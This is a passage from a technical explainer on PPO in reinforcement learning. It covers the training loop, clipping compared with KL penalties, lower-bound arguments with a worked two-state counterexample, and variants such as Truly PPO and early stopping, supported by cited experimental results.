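PPO programs routinely make such shifts. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents that the standard code subtracts the mean advantage of each minibatch, the small group of samples used for one gradient step, and divides by the standard deviation. A sample's advantage can therefore change sign depending on which other samples are in its minibatch. The practical effect may be small, though. The guide cites a large experimental comparison in which normalizing each minibatch made little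 difference to performance.

### The training loop

Since the objective often has many equally good optima, the result depends on how PPO searches for them. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the old policy, often in several copies of the environment at once, and record the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities.
2. Estimate the advantage of every sampled action with the help of the value network. These estimates stay fixed for the rest of the update, apart from the normalization.
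3. Shuffle the samples, split them into minibatches, and take one gradient step on the clipped objective for each minibatch. Repeat this for several epochs.
4. Make the current network the old policy, discard the batch and start again.

For Atari games, Schulman and colleagues ran eight copies of the game for 128 steps each. They split the resulting 1,024 samples into four minibatches and made three passes, or 12 gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in their robot experiments. If the policy and the value network share weights, the objective also subtracts the value network's prediction error. It can also include a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

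At the first gradient step, every ratio is still 1, so clipping does nothing. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) stresses that this step is identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate. Its size depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate, not on ε. With only one step per batch, clipping would never take effect. For debugging, the ICLR Blog Track recommends checking that all ratios equal 1 on the first minibatch, because any other value means the program has failed to reproduce the probabilities it recorded.

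From the second step on, some ratios may be outside the range, and their samples contribute no gradient if the ratio moved in the direction the advantage favours. Clipping therefore takes effect only after a ratio has left the range. Liu says ratios tend to stay moderate in practice partly because they start at r = 1 and the steps are modest, even though the objective allows much larger ratios.

### Penalizing the KL divergence instead

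The PPO paper also proposed a version without clipping, which subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

average of r · A − β · KL(π_old‖π_new)

The KL-penalized objective resembles the lower bound in the TRPO theorem, but it uses the mean KL divergence over the batch and a coefficient β chosen by experience. Because no fixed β suits every problem, Schulman and colleagues adjust it after each update to keep the divergence near a target set by the user. The program halves β if the measured divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, these thresholds are about 0.007 and 0.015. The new β applies only to the next update, so a single update can still miss the target widely. Schulman and colleagues saw this occasionally, but β adapted quickly.

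A penalty can reverse a step that went too far. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, explain that after a large step, the penalty's gradient opposes the change and moves the policy back before the program collects new data. The optimum is also better defined. If the penalty uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_new‖π_old), the best policy has an exact formula, which Liu gives in a companion note, *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO* (2026):

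π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · exp( A(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. At the robot's fork with β = 1, this gives the tunnel a probability of 0.20. Adding a constant to both advantages multiplies both terms by the same factor, which Z(s) cancels, so the answer doesn't change. Larger advantages also lead to larger ratios, whereas the clipped objective with noisy estimates uses only the sign of the average.

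### Which version works better?

Schulman and colleagues also tested clipping and both kinds of KL penalty in the 2017 experiments where the plain surrogate scored −0.39. All the scores are on the same scale, where a random policy gets 0. Each score is the average of 21 runs of a million time steps, with three runs on each of the seven robot tasks.

| Method | Best score | Scores at other settings |
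|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.82 (ε = 0.2) | 0.76 (ε = 0.1), 0.70 (ε = 0.3) |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 (target 0.01) | 0.71 (target 0.03), 0.68 (target 0.003) |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 (β = 3) | 0.71 (β = 1), 0.69 (β = 10), 0.62 (β = 0.3) |
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 | |

Clipping scored highest and became the standard version. Its margin over the adaptive penalty was small for 21 runs, and with ε = 0.3 it scored below the best setting of either penalty. Its lead over the unrestricted surrogate was much larger, but that gap depends on other settings that the experiment kept fixed. Engstrom and colleagues later tuned an unclipped version separately, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. The unclipped version scored 2,867 against standard PPO's 3,292 on a walking robot, 2,371 against 2,513 on a hopping one, and 831 against 806 on a humanoid. Its tuned policy learning rates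 were five to eight times smaller, so shorter steps probably made up for some of the missing clipping. Wang and colleagues, who did not retune in this way, found that performance collapsed on all six of their tasks when they removed clipping or widened ε to 0.6.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) compared the clipped objective with several others, though not with the KL penalty alone. The clipped objective did best on four of five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. They recommend starting with ε = 0.25 and trying both lower and higher values.

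The most recent comparison of clipping with a penalty, *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026), used seven tasks and five seeds. The methods performed similarly on five tasks, but the penalties scored lower on the two with the most complicated bodies. On the four-legged Ant, clipping scored 2,193, the adaptive penalty 159 and the fixed penalty 16. On the Humanoid, the scores were 660, 553 and 342. The settings for all methods came from a search on three other tasks, so some of the gap may be due to poor tuning. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their adaptive penalty beat standard PPO on three of six tasks but scored only 3,612 against 6,621 on the Humanoid. The seven tasks used in 2017 included neither of these robots. Hsu and colleagues found the two approaches comparable on simulated robots when the policy drew its actions from a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded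 interval, instead of the usual Gaussian.

Colletti and Holzinger attribute the gap to the single coefficient. A β large enough to restrain the few samples whose ratios have moved far also holds back the many that have barely moved, whereas clipping affects only samples outside the range. They support this with an identity showing that the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped objective with a KL penalty whose coefficient is −r · A for each sample that PPO clips and zero for all others. The identity is correct, but only because this coefficient exactly cancels the sample's own gradient. The coefficient is negative for a good action, while an ordinary KL penalty has a positive one for every sample. The identity therefore only restates what clipping does to each gradient, and is no reason to expect that clipping limits the KL divergence as a real penalty would.

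## Is the clipped objective a lower bound on the true return?

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues twice call the clipped objective a lower bound, but on different quantities. In the introduction, they say that it bounds "the performance of the policy" (the return), which is false in general. Where they derive the formula, they correctly say that it bounds "the unclipped objective" (the plain surrogate). The two claims are easy to confuse because the paper also describes the TRPO theorem in nearly the same words as the first. That description is correct, since the surrogate minus a large enough KL penalty is a lower bound on the return.

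Schulman and colleagues illustrate the bound with a plot of the first PPO update on a hopping robot. The clipped objective lies below the plain surrogate and peaks where the KL divergence from the old policy is about 0.02. Both curves are surrogates, so the plot doesn't show whether either lies below the true return.

To compare the three quantities, write L_clip for the clipped objective on the same scale as the surrogate L:

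L_clip(π_new) = J(π_old) + 1/(1 − γ) × the average of min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The minimum ensures that L_clip ≤ L, but L_clip ≤ J follows only if the surrogate stays below the return or clipping removes at least the amount by which the surrogate exceeds it. The first condition fails for the delivery robot's full update, which raised the surrogate by 0.23 and lowered the return by 0.13. The second fails near the old policy, where every ratio is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so clipping removes nothing and the clipped objective equals the surrogate, including its errors. By contrast, TRPO's penalty is positive as soon as the policy changes in any state.

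Ivanov (2019), in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, presents PPO with both clipping and a KL penalty. If the penalty is the one in the TRPO theorem, the combination is a valid bound:

L_clip − C · KL_max ≤ L − C · KL_max ≤ J

All three expressions are equal at the old policy, so maximizing the first one can't lower the return. Clipping can therefore be added to TRPO's bound but can't replace the penalty. Ivanov notes that many implementations leave the penalty out, and that the remaining objective is not generally a lower bound. *ExO-PPO* (2026) describes PPO as clipping the ratio and ignoring the second term of the improvement bound. *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry* (Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) states that the clipped objective does not generally guarantee improvement, because it is not a lower bound on the change in return.

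### A two-state counterexample

In the delivery robot example, the clipped objective peaked at a policy that improved on the old one. It can also peak at a policy that is worse than the old one, as in the following invented problem.

Every run starts in a first state. Going Right ends the run with no reward, and going Left leads to a second state. There, Left pays 0.1 and Right pays 2.1, and the run ends. The discount factor is 1. The policy can't tell the two states apart, so it goes Left with the same probability q in both. Its return is

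J = q × (0.1q + 2.1(1 − q)) = 2.1q − 2q²

Earning 2.1 takes a Left followed by a Right, so the policy has to compromise. The best value of q is 0.525.

Suppose the old policy has q = 0.5, which gives a return of 0.55. In the first state, the exact advantages are +0.55 for Left and −0.55 for Right. In the second state, they are −1 for Left and +1 for Right.

The ratio is 2q for Left and 2(1 − q) for Right. With ε = 0.2, both reach the edge of the clipping range at q = 0.6. Up to that point, the clipped objective equals the surrogate and rises. Beyond it, the samples from the first state stop raising the objective while those from the second state keep lowering it, so the objective falls. It peaks at q = 0.6, 0.01 above its starting value. But the true return there is 0.54, which is 0.01 lower than before the update, even though every ratio is still within the clipping range and every advantage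 was correct.

A penalty like TRPO's would have prevented this. The theorem's constant is infinite at γ = 1, but the coupling proof still works for a two-step run. The policies disagree in the first state with probability |q − 0.5|. After a disagreement, the error is at most 4 · |q − 0.5|, because the largest advantage is 1. The penalty is therefore 4(q − 0.5)². The table shows how each quantity changes from its value at q = 0.5.

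| q | Clipped objective | True return | Surrogate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5125 | +0.0013 | +0.0009 | +0.0006 |
| 0.525 | +0.0025 | +0.0013 | 0 |
| 0.55 | +0.005 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 0.6 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.95 |

The last column never exceeds the true change, and its peak at q = 0.5125 is a real but tiny improvement. The clipped objective is above the true change up to about q = 0.63, below it at 0.7, and above it again at 1, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the return.

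If each update recomputes the advantages exactly and moves to the peak of the new clipped objective, repeated updates take q from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.52, 0.616, 0.539 and 0.447. The return goes from 0.550 to 0.540, 0.551, 0.535, 0.551 and 0.539, so three of the five updates lower it. The policy keeps overshooting the best value of q because the clip width sets the step length, however small the slope is.

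Real PPO might do better on this problem, because it takes a limited number of gradient steps and the slope between 0.5 and 0.6 is shallow. If the first update stopped short of q = 0.55, the return would rise. The learning rate and the number of epochs would then have prevented the loss, since clipping has no effect before q = 0.6. The example also depends on the states sharing one probability. If each state had its own, the update would improve both choices.

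### Where the error comes from

The performance difference identity accounts for the whole error. At q = 0.6, the new policy's choices in the first state have an average advantage of 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.55 = +0.11. In the second state the average is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. The old policy reaches the second state on half of its runs, so the surrogate changes by

0.11 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.01

The new policy reaches the second state on 60% of its runs, so the true change is

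0.11 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.01

The difference of 0.02 is the extra 0.1 visits per run times the 0.2 lost on each visit.

*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (Tang, Valko and Munos, 2020) writes the change in return as a series that shows this error explicitly. Each first-order term contains one factor of r − 1, and the sum of these terms is the surrogate's gain. Each second-order term multiplies r − 1 at one step by r − 1 at a later step and by the advantage of the later action. Third-order terms involve three different steps, and so on. Including more orders corrects the old data more completely, and the full series is equivalent to weighting by the ratios of all the actions in a run.

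In the two-state problem, the series ends at the second-order term because a run has at most two steps. The old policy goes Left in the first state with probability 0.5, and r − 1 for that action is 0.2. In the second state, r − 1 times the advantage averages −0.2. The product of these three numbers is 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.02, which equals the missing amount.

Clipping doesn't remove this error because the error comes from combinations of ratios at different steps, while the objective clips each ratio separately. For example, ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 are each allowed, regardless of their combined effect. Tang and colleagues propose adding the second-order term to the objective, which approximates the return more closely but can make the estimate noisier.

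The gradient has the same problem. Between q = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the clipped objective has a constant gradient of 0.1. The true gradient is 0.1 − 4(q − 0.5), which falls to zero at q = 0.525 and to −0.3 at q = 0.6. Döring and colleagues prove, for a slightly simplified form of clipping, that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the distance between the old and new network weights. In this example, the error grows by 4 for every unit of q. A small error is harmless when the true gradient is large, but near the best policy the true gradient is small, so even a modest error can make the clipped gradient point the wrong way.

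### How narrow would the clip have to be?

In the two-state problem, a clip width of ε puts the peak of the first update at q = 0.5 × (1 + ε), and the return changes by 0.05ε − 0.5ε². Any width below 0.1 would make that update an improvement, and 0.05 would give the largest gain. Finding these numbers required complete knowledge of the problem, but the TRPO theorem lets us calculate a width without that knowledge.

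Suppose an update moves every ratio exactly to the edge of the range, either 1 + ε or 1 − ε, so that TV = ε/2 in every state. In the same best case as before, with advantages of +A_max for the actions that become more likely and −A_max for the rest, the two sides of the theorem are:

- **Largest gain in the surrogate:** ε · A_max / (1 − γ)
- **TRPO's penalty:** 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)² × (ε/2)² = γ · ε² · A_max / (1 − γ)²

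With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the gain is 20 × A_max and the penalty is 396 × A_max. The gain is larger than the penalty only if

ε < (1 − γ)/γ

which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99, a twentieth of PPO's usual clip width.

| Discount factor γ | Clip width must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 |

ε = 0.2 would pass only if γ were below 0.83, so that rewards mattered over only about six steps. Even the widths in the table are optimistic, because most actions have advantages much smaller than A_max. If the typical advantage is a tenth of the largest, the permissible width is also ten times smaller. The calculation also assumes that the ratios stay inside the range, which clipping alone does not ensure.

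Under the ideal assumptions, the guaranteed gain is greatest when ε is half the limit. For γ = 0.99, that is ε ≈ 0.005, where the theorem guarantees an improvement of about A_max/4 per update. PPO could run with such a narrow clip, but it would make little use of each batch, because an action's samples would stop contributing once its probability had changed by half a percent.

One weakness of TRPO's bound is that it uses the largest TV in any state. Lascu and colleagues prove a bound that averages TV² instead. One average is over the states the old policy visits. The other is over the states reached by following the old policy for a while, taking one action on which the two policies differ, and then following the new policy. This helps when the policy changes a lot in a few rarely visited states. But it doesn't justify a wider clip when every ratio is at the edge of the clipping range, because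 TV is then ε/2 in every state. Both averages of TV² equal its maximum, and the penalty is the same as in their statement of the TRPO bound.

Tang and colleagues derive the same limit differently. Their series converges if the summed absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities is below (1 − γ)/γ in every state. When every ratio is at the edge of the clipping range, that sum is ε. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state problem γ is 1, so any change in the policy violates the condition, yet the series ends after two terms and is exact.

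### Discount factors close to 1

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that the return won't fall by more than 376 × A_max, even if the surrogate makes its largest possible gain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and A_max is 1, this allows a loss of 376 from a return that can never exceed 100. No update could lose that much, so the bound is vacuous. The delivery robot improved with ε = 0.2, although the theorem couldn't have guaranteed improvement at γ = 0.9.

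Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that TRPO and its relatives perform best with discount factors near 1, such as 0.99 or 0.995, where the bounds are weakest. If we multiply the returns by 1 − γ to put them on a per-step scale, the true difference between two policies approaches the finite difference between their long-run average rewards as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, prove that on the same scale both TRPO's bound and the one from Achiam and colleagues go to minus infinity, which makes them useless in this limit.

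The older proofs allow for a changed action to affect the rest of the run, but in many environments the effect fades. A walking robot that stumbles, for example, may be walking normally a second later. Dai and Gluzman replace the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound on state visits with a coefficient that measures how long such effects last under the new policy. They prove that no smaller coefficient works for a bound of this form.

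For example, suppose that from any state there is at least a 10% chance of returning to the starting distribution at the next step. At γ = 0.99, Dai and Gluzman's formula then limits the coefficient to 2/(0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 18, compared with 100 under the older bound. The same calculation limits the clip width to about 0.055 instead of 0.01. As γ approaches 1, this limit approaches 0.05, while the older one approaches zero. PPO's usual clip width of 0.2 is still too wide for a guarantee, but the gap is much smaller, so much of the original gap came from a worst-case assumption in the proof that this environment doesn't meet.

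The refined bound is hard to use during training because the coefficient depends on how the environment behaves under a policy that has not yet run. But it shows that a guarantee can fail to cover an update for reasons that have little to do with the update. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Fibration Policy Optimization*. They prove that when γ = 1, the trust region justified by the TRPO theorem contains only the old policy, and add that this does not rule out a useful trust region of another size.

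### One-step problems

The clipped objective is a true lower bound when each run consists of a single action. The new policy can't change which states it visits, because the environment chooses the only state before the policy acts. With correct advantages, the surrogate then equals the return for every policy, and

L_clip ≤ L = J

All three are equal at the old policy, so any update that doesn't lower the clipped objective doesn't lower the return either. TRPO is based on the same minorise-maximise argument.

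This holds for every ε, because the proof uses only the minimum. The formula for the permissible width also sets no limit when γ = 0, since later steps don't matter and (1 − γ)/γ is infinite. In a one-step problem, improvement doesn't require clipping, because the unclipped surrogate equals the return.

*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2026) applies the one-step case to robot control. At each moment, the controller draws 1,024 candidate sequences of commands from a probability distribution and simulates each from the robot's present state. It then shifts the distribution towards the sequences that performed better in simulation, carries out the first command and plans again. A whole sequence counts as one action and the present state is fixed, so there is no shift in state visits to account for.

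Their objective is the *free energy*, F = −τ · ln Z. Here Z is the average of exp(−cost/τ) over the sampling distribution, and the temperature τ controls how strongly cheap sequences dominate. The free energy lies between the lowest possible cost and the average cost. They define the advantage of a sequence u as

A(u) = exp(−cost(u)/τ) / Z_old − 1

which averages zero under the old distribution. The change in free energy is then exactly

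F_new − F_old = −τ · ln(1 + the average of r · A)

The clipped average can't exceed the average of r · A, so if the clipped average is zero or more, the free energy doesn't rise. With τ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, a clipped average of 0.1 would guarantee that the free energy falls by at least 0.25 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.024.

The guarantee covers each planning problem separately, so it doesn't ensure that the robot will reach better states over a whole journey. It also applies to the free energy, not the average cost. The free energy can fall while the average cost rises, for instance if the new distribution produces more very low-cost sequences along with more very high-cost ones.

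The proof doesn't limit the clip width, so they could use a very wide one, ε = 0.9. They took 100 gradient steps per batch. A simulated four-legged robot with a target speed of 1.5 metres per second averaged 1.29, compared with 1.01 for the standard method, which makes one update per batch and took nearly the same computing time. A method that simulated new sequences in five stages reached 1.32 but took about four times as long.

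### Samples and learned values

The one-step guarantee applies to averages over infinitely many samples, but PPO maximizes an average over one batch. The clipped objective is a lower bound only on that batch's estimate of the return.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average, at 1.5. A batch contains two samples of each action, and both samples of the second give 0, which has a probability of one in four. The batch average is 0.5, so the estimated advantages are +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. With ε = 0.2, raising the first action's probability to 0.6 increases the clipped objective by 0.1, to its maximum, but lowers the true return from 1.25 to 1.2. Every probability from 0.6 to 1 maximizes this objective, and at 1 the true return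 is only 1.

Larger batches make such mistakes rarer, but maximization still favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab warn that, in their setting, optimizing the batch estimate can concentrate the distribution on a few sequences that did well. They give this as their reason for clipping, which the exact objective doesn't need.

An error in a learned value doesn't always invalidate the guarantee. In a one-step problem, PPO can compute the advantage by subtracting the value network's prediction for the state from the observed reward. If the prediction is wrong by c, every advantage in that state shifts by c. The clipped average then starts from c instead of zero, and its upper limit, the average of r · A, also shifts by c. The two shifts cancel, so an update that doesn't lower the clipped average still can't lower the return. The error can still change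 which policy PPO chooses, as Liu showed.

An error that differs between actions, such as one from a learned reward model, invalidates the bound. Correcting for errors of up to c requires Achiam's extra penalty of 2c · TV. In the two-action example, the correct update raises the second action's probability to 0.6 and gains 0.05, with a TV of 0.1. Errors of 0.3 could outweigh that gain, since 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06.

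Errors of this kind are hard to avoid in longer problems. PPO usually adds up the observed rewards for some steps and uses the value network's prediction for everything after that. Different actions lead to different later states, so mistakes in those predictions affect some actions more than others. Ivanov explains that these mistakes bias the gradient, whereas a wrong prediction for the current state does not. Using the complete reward of each run would avoid the bias but make the estimates much noisier.

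PPO also leaves out the surrogate's weights γᵗ and counts every sample in the batch equally. At γ = 0.99, a sample from step 200 should count about 13% as much as one from the start. Ivanov writes that the resulting gradient does not correspond to optimizing any reasonable objective, while Döring and colleagues keep the weights in their proofs but regard leaving them out as harmless.

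## Does clipping keep the new policy close to the old one, and can it be made to?

Clipping can fail to keep the new policy close to the old one in two ways, both of which happen in practice. The ratios of the sampled actions can leave the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, or they can stay inside it while the probabilities of other actions change.

### How ratios leave the range

Gradients from other samples can still move the ratio of a clipped sample. In the Truly PPO paper, Wang and colleagues give a condition for them to push it further out. Let g be the gradient of the whole clipped objective and ∇r the gradient of the clipped sample's ratio, both with respect to the weights. If

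A · (g · ∇r) > 0

then any small enough gradient step moves the ratio even further from 1. The condition holds when the rest of the batch pulls the network the same way as the sample did before PPO clipped it. The street samples did this to the tunnel's ratio at the delivery robot's fork, and Liu's leaky clipping has the same cause.

Momentum adds to the drift. PPO programs usually use Adam, an optimizer that follows a running average of past gradients. By default, each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in that average. If a steady gradient suddenly drops to zero, the next steps are about 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 times as long as before, and so on, which adds up to about nine more full steps.

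Wang and colleagues checked the condition on a million samples from simulated robot tasks, and it held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. On three of their six tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping range at the end of an update. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the range ended at 1.2. Clipping did still limit how far the policy moved. When they raised ε to 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences were much larger, and with ε = 0.6 the divergence in a single state could reach 40.

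### What the sampled ratios leave out

Suppose a state has three actions with old probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first action. An update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first action's ratio is still exactly 1, so PPO's clipped objective does not reflect the change in this state. But the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.2, and the KL divergence from old to new is infinite because the third action now has zero probability.

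Wang and colleagues prove that in any state with three or more actions, the sampled action's ratio can be inside the range while the KL divergence is infinite. The same problem arises with the Gaussian policies that control robots. For example, suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 0. A new policy with mean 0.215 and standard deviation 0.1 has almost the same density at 0, so r is almost 1. But the KL divergence is about 50, and TV is about 0.8.

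*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* replies that the TRPO theorem rests on TV, not on the KL divergence, and that TV is bounded if all the ratios are. If every ratio lies between m and M, then

TV ≤ min( 1/m − 1, M − 1 )

For PPO's range, the right-hand side is ε. The identity from Queeney and colleagues gives an even better limit of ε/2.

This argument needs *every* ratio to be in the range, including those of actions not in the batch. If they all are, the KL divergence is also at most −ln(1 − ε), which is about 0.22 for ε = 0.2. In the example with three actions, the second ratio is 1.67 and the third is 0, but PPO never computes either. So whether the ratios stay in the range for all actions or only for the sampled ones matters more here than the choice between TV and KL.

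Large batches narrow that gap. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple Policy Optimization* that the infinite divergence is an extreme case that relies on a single sample. With enough samples, the batch includes other actions from similar states, and half the mean of |r − 1| becomes a fair estimate of the average TV.

However, PPO doesn't keep even the sampled ratios in range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5 on the four-legged Ant task with a clip width of 0.1, the setting that gave PPO its best score there. The learning rate fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero. More epochs per batch widened the spread. With such ratios, the formula above only limits TV to 3.5, which rules nothing out because TV can't exceed 1.

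PPO can stay close to the old policy on average even when the ratios on rare actions are extreme. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO's largest ratios consistently broke the limit that clipping is meant to enforce, while its mean KL divergence stayed within the 0.07 bound they used for TRPO.

### Is clipping what makes PPO work?

If clipping restrains the policy so loosely, something else may explain PPO's success. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO comes from code-level optimizations, which are details that appear only in the code or that the papers mention in passing. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier tested PPO with clipping but without extras such as reward scaling and a clipped loss for the value network. This version did not keep the new policy close to the old one, and it did not learn well.

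Wang and colleagues say that earlier work concluded that performance depends on the tricks and not on clipping. They disagree, because PPO also failed when they kept the tricks and loosened or removed the clipping. But the two results are compatible. Each experiment changed one part of a working program and left the rest unchanged, which shows that the part was needed at those settings. When Engstrom and colleagues retuned PPO without clipping, it performed nearly as well as the standard version with a much lower learning rate.

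Even with clipping, how close the new policy stays to the old one seems to depend a good deal on the learning rate. In the experiments in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, clipped PPO with a constant learning rate soon stopped improving on Ant and Humanoid at every clip width tried. Gradually lowering the rate, which is one of the code-level details, helped.

It is also unclear how much staying in range matters for performance. In their 2025 work on value networks, Wang and colleagues trained a hopping robot with one epoch per batch and with ten (32 and 320 gradient steps in their default setup), using ε = 0.2 for both. The ratios stayed in range with one epoch. With ten, the largest ratio consistently left the range, but the robot scored higher.

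This comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratios, because PPO trains its value network in the same loop as its policy. Ten epochs therefore give the value network ten times as many steps as one epoch does, and Wang and colleagues think this explains the better score. They think clipping helps mainly because it limits how much the policy changes while the value network catches up. More policy steps don't always help. On Ant and Humanoid, PPO did much better with two epochs and larger minibatches, which cut the steps per batch from 320 to 8.

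### Reversing the slope

The Truly PPO paper replaces the flat part of the clipped objective with a slope in the opposite direction, called a rollback. For a good action with r above 1 + ε, the sample's term becomes

( (1 + α)(1 + ε) − α · r ) · A

where α sets how steeply the term falls. With ε = 0.2, α = 0.3 and A = +1, the term is 1.2 at the edge and 1.11 at r = 1.5. Bad actions with r below 1 − ε get the mirror image.

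Wang and colleagues prove that a small step with the rollback leaves a clipped sample's ratio closer to 1 than the same step with ordinary clipping would. This requires that the clipped samples, taken together, would otherwise have pulled the ratio outwards. The result compares two steps and doesn't guarantee that the ratio ends up inside the range.

A second theorem does say so, for exact maximization and α growing to infinity. But it overlooks actions whose ratio moves *against* their advantage. Take three actions with these old probabilities and advantages:

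| Action | Advantage | Old probability | Best new probability | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Second | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Third | −7.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

With ε = 0.2, an infinitely steep rollback stops the first action's ratio at 1.2 and the third's at 0.8. Moving probability from the second action to the first still raises the objective, because the second action's advantage is positive but smaller. The second action's ratio falls to 0.4, far outside the range, and the rollback doesn't apply because the action's advantage is positive. The proof assumes that returning to the old policy in such a state would raise the objective, but here it would lower it from 0.272 to 0.

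### Measuring the KL divergence in each state

A rollback on the ratio still ignores actions that the batch missed. Truly PPO, the final version of the method, therefore decides when to intervene by looking at the KL divergence in the sample's state. The network outputs the whole action distribution, so the program can calculate this divergence over all actions. Each sample contributes

r · A − α · KL, if KL ≥ δ and r · A ≥ A

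r · A − α · δ, otherwise

Inside the trust region, the penalty is constant, so it has no gradient. Outside it, the penalty pulls the policy back, but only for samples whose term is at least as high as before the update. The experiments used δ = 0.03 and α = 5 on most robot tasks.

Wang and colleagues prove that a version of this objective can't lower the return, but the proof requires three things that the program lacks: the largest KL divergence over all states, exact maximization, and an α equal to the constant from the TRPO theorem. PPO's objective drops the factor 1/(1 − γ), so the constant becomes 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ), or 396 × A_max at γ = 0.99. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 1, as they do after the usual normalization, A_max is at least 1, and an α of 5 is at least about 80 times too small.

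The methods performed as follows, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | PPO | Rollback on the ratio | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,857 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,159 |
| Walker2d | 3,276 | 3,850 | 4,085 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 3,264 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 94 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 |

Truly PPO also learned faster on the harder tasks. On Walker2d it reached a score of 3,000 after 244,000 time steps, while PPO took 454,000. The rollback on the ratio left far fewer samples out of range than standard PPO did, but it did not significantly improve performance on Atari games.

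Keeping the new policy closer to the old one didn't always raise the score. Wang and colleagues also tested the KL trigger without a penalty, so that samples outside the trust region contributed no gradient. On some tasks this version kept the largest KL divergence lower than Truly PPO did, but Truly PPO scored better on five of the six robot tasks.

### Stopping early

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* limits the number of gradient steps instead of clipping the objective. Its algorithm, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), maximizes the plain surrogate until the mean of |r − 1| passes a threshold, then stops training on the batch and collects new samples. The experiments used a threshold of 0.25, which corresponds to an average total variation distance of 0.125.

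The paper derives this rule from a bound of its own:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × ( the average of r · A − γ · A_max / (1 − γ) × the average of |r − 1| )

This is the bound from Achiam and colleagues with B(π_new) replaced by the larger A_max. The replacement makes every term easy to estimate, but when γ is 0.5 or more, the bound can't guarantee an improvement for any update, however small. Since the advantages average to zero, the average of r · A equals the average of (r − 1) · A, which is at most A_max times the average of |r − 1|. The penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times that same limit, or 99 times at γ = 0.99, and this factor is at least 1 whenever γ is 0.5 or more. In the original bound, B(π_new) shrinks along with the step, so that bound can still guarantee an improvement for small steps.

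The paper says only that the theoretical constant would make the steps too small, and it chooses the threshold by experiment. So ESPO's limit comes with no proof of improvement, though it does check something close to the right distance. ESPO makes this check after the step and keeps the step that crossed the threshold, whereas TRPO's line search would have shortened it.

In five runs per task, ESPO clearly beat PPO and TRPO on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d, and on three humanoid tasks from another benchmark. PPO had a tuned clip width and a falling learning rate in these comparisons. Clipped PPO also did much better than usual on four tasks when it stopped once the estimated KL divergence passed 0.01, and its ratios stayed within bounds. This suggests that the number of steps is at least as important as the shape of the objective. The evidence is weaker for training on many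 machines. On Ant, PPO with ten parallel workers beat ESPO with one, and ESPO needed ten workers to match it.

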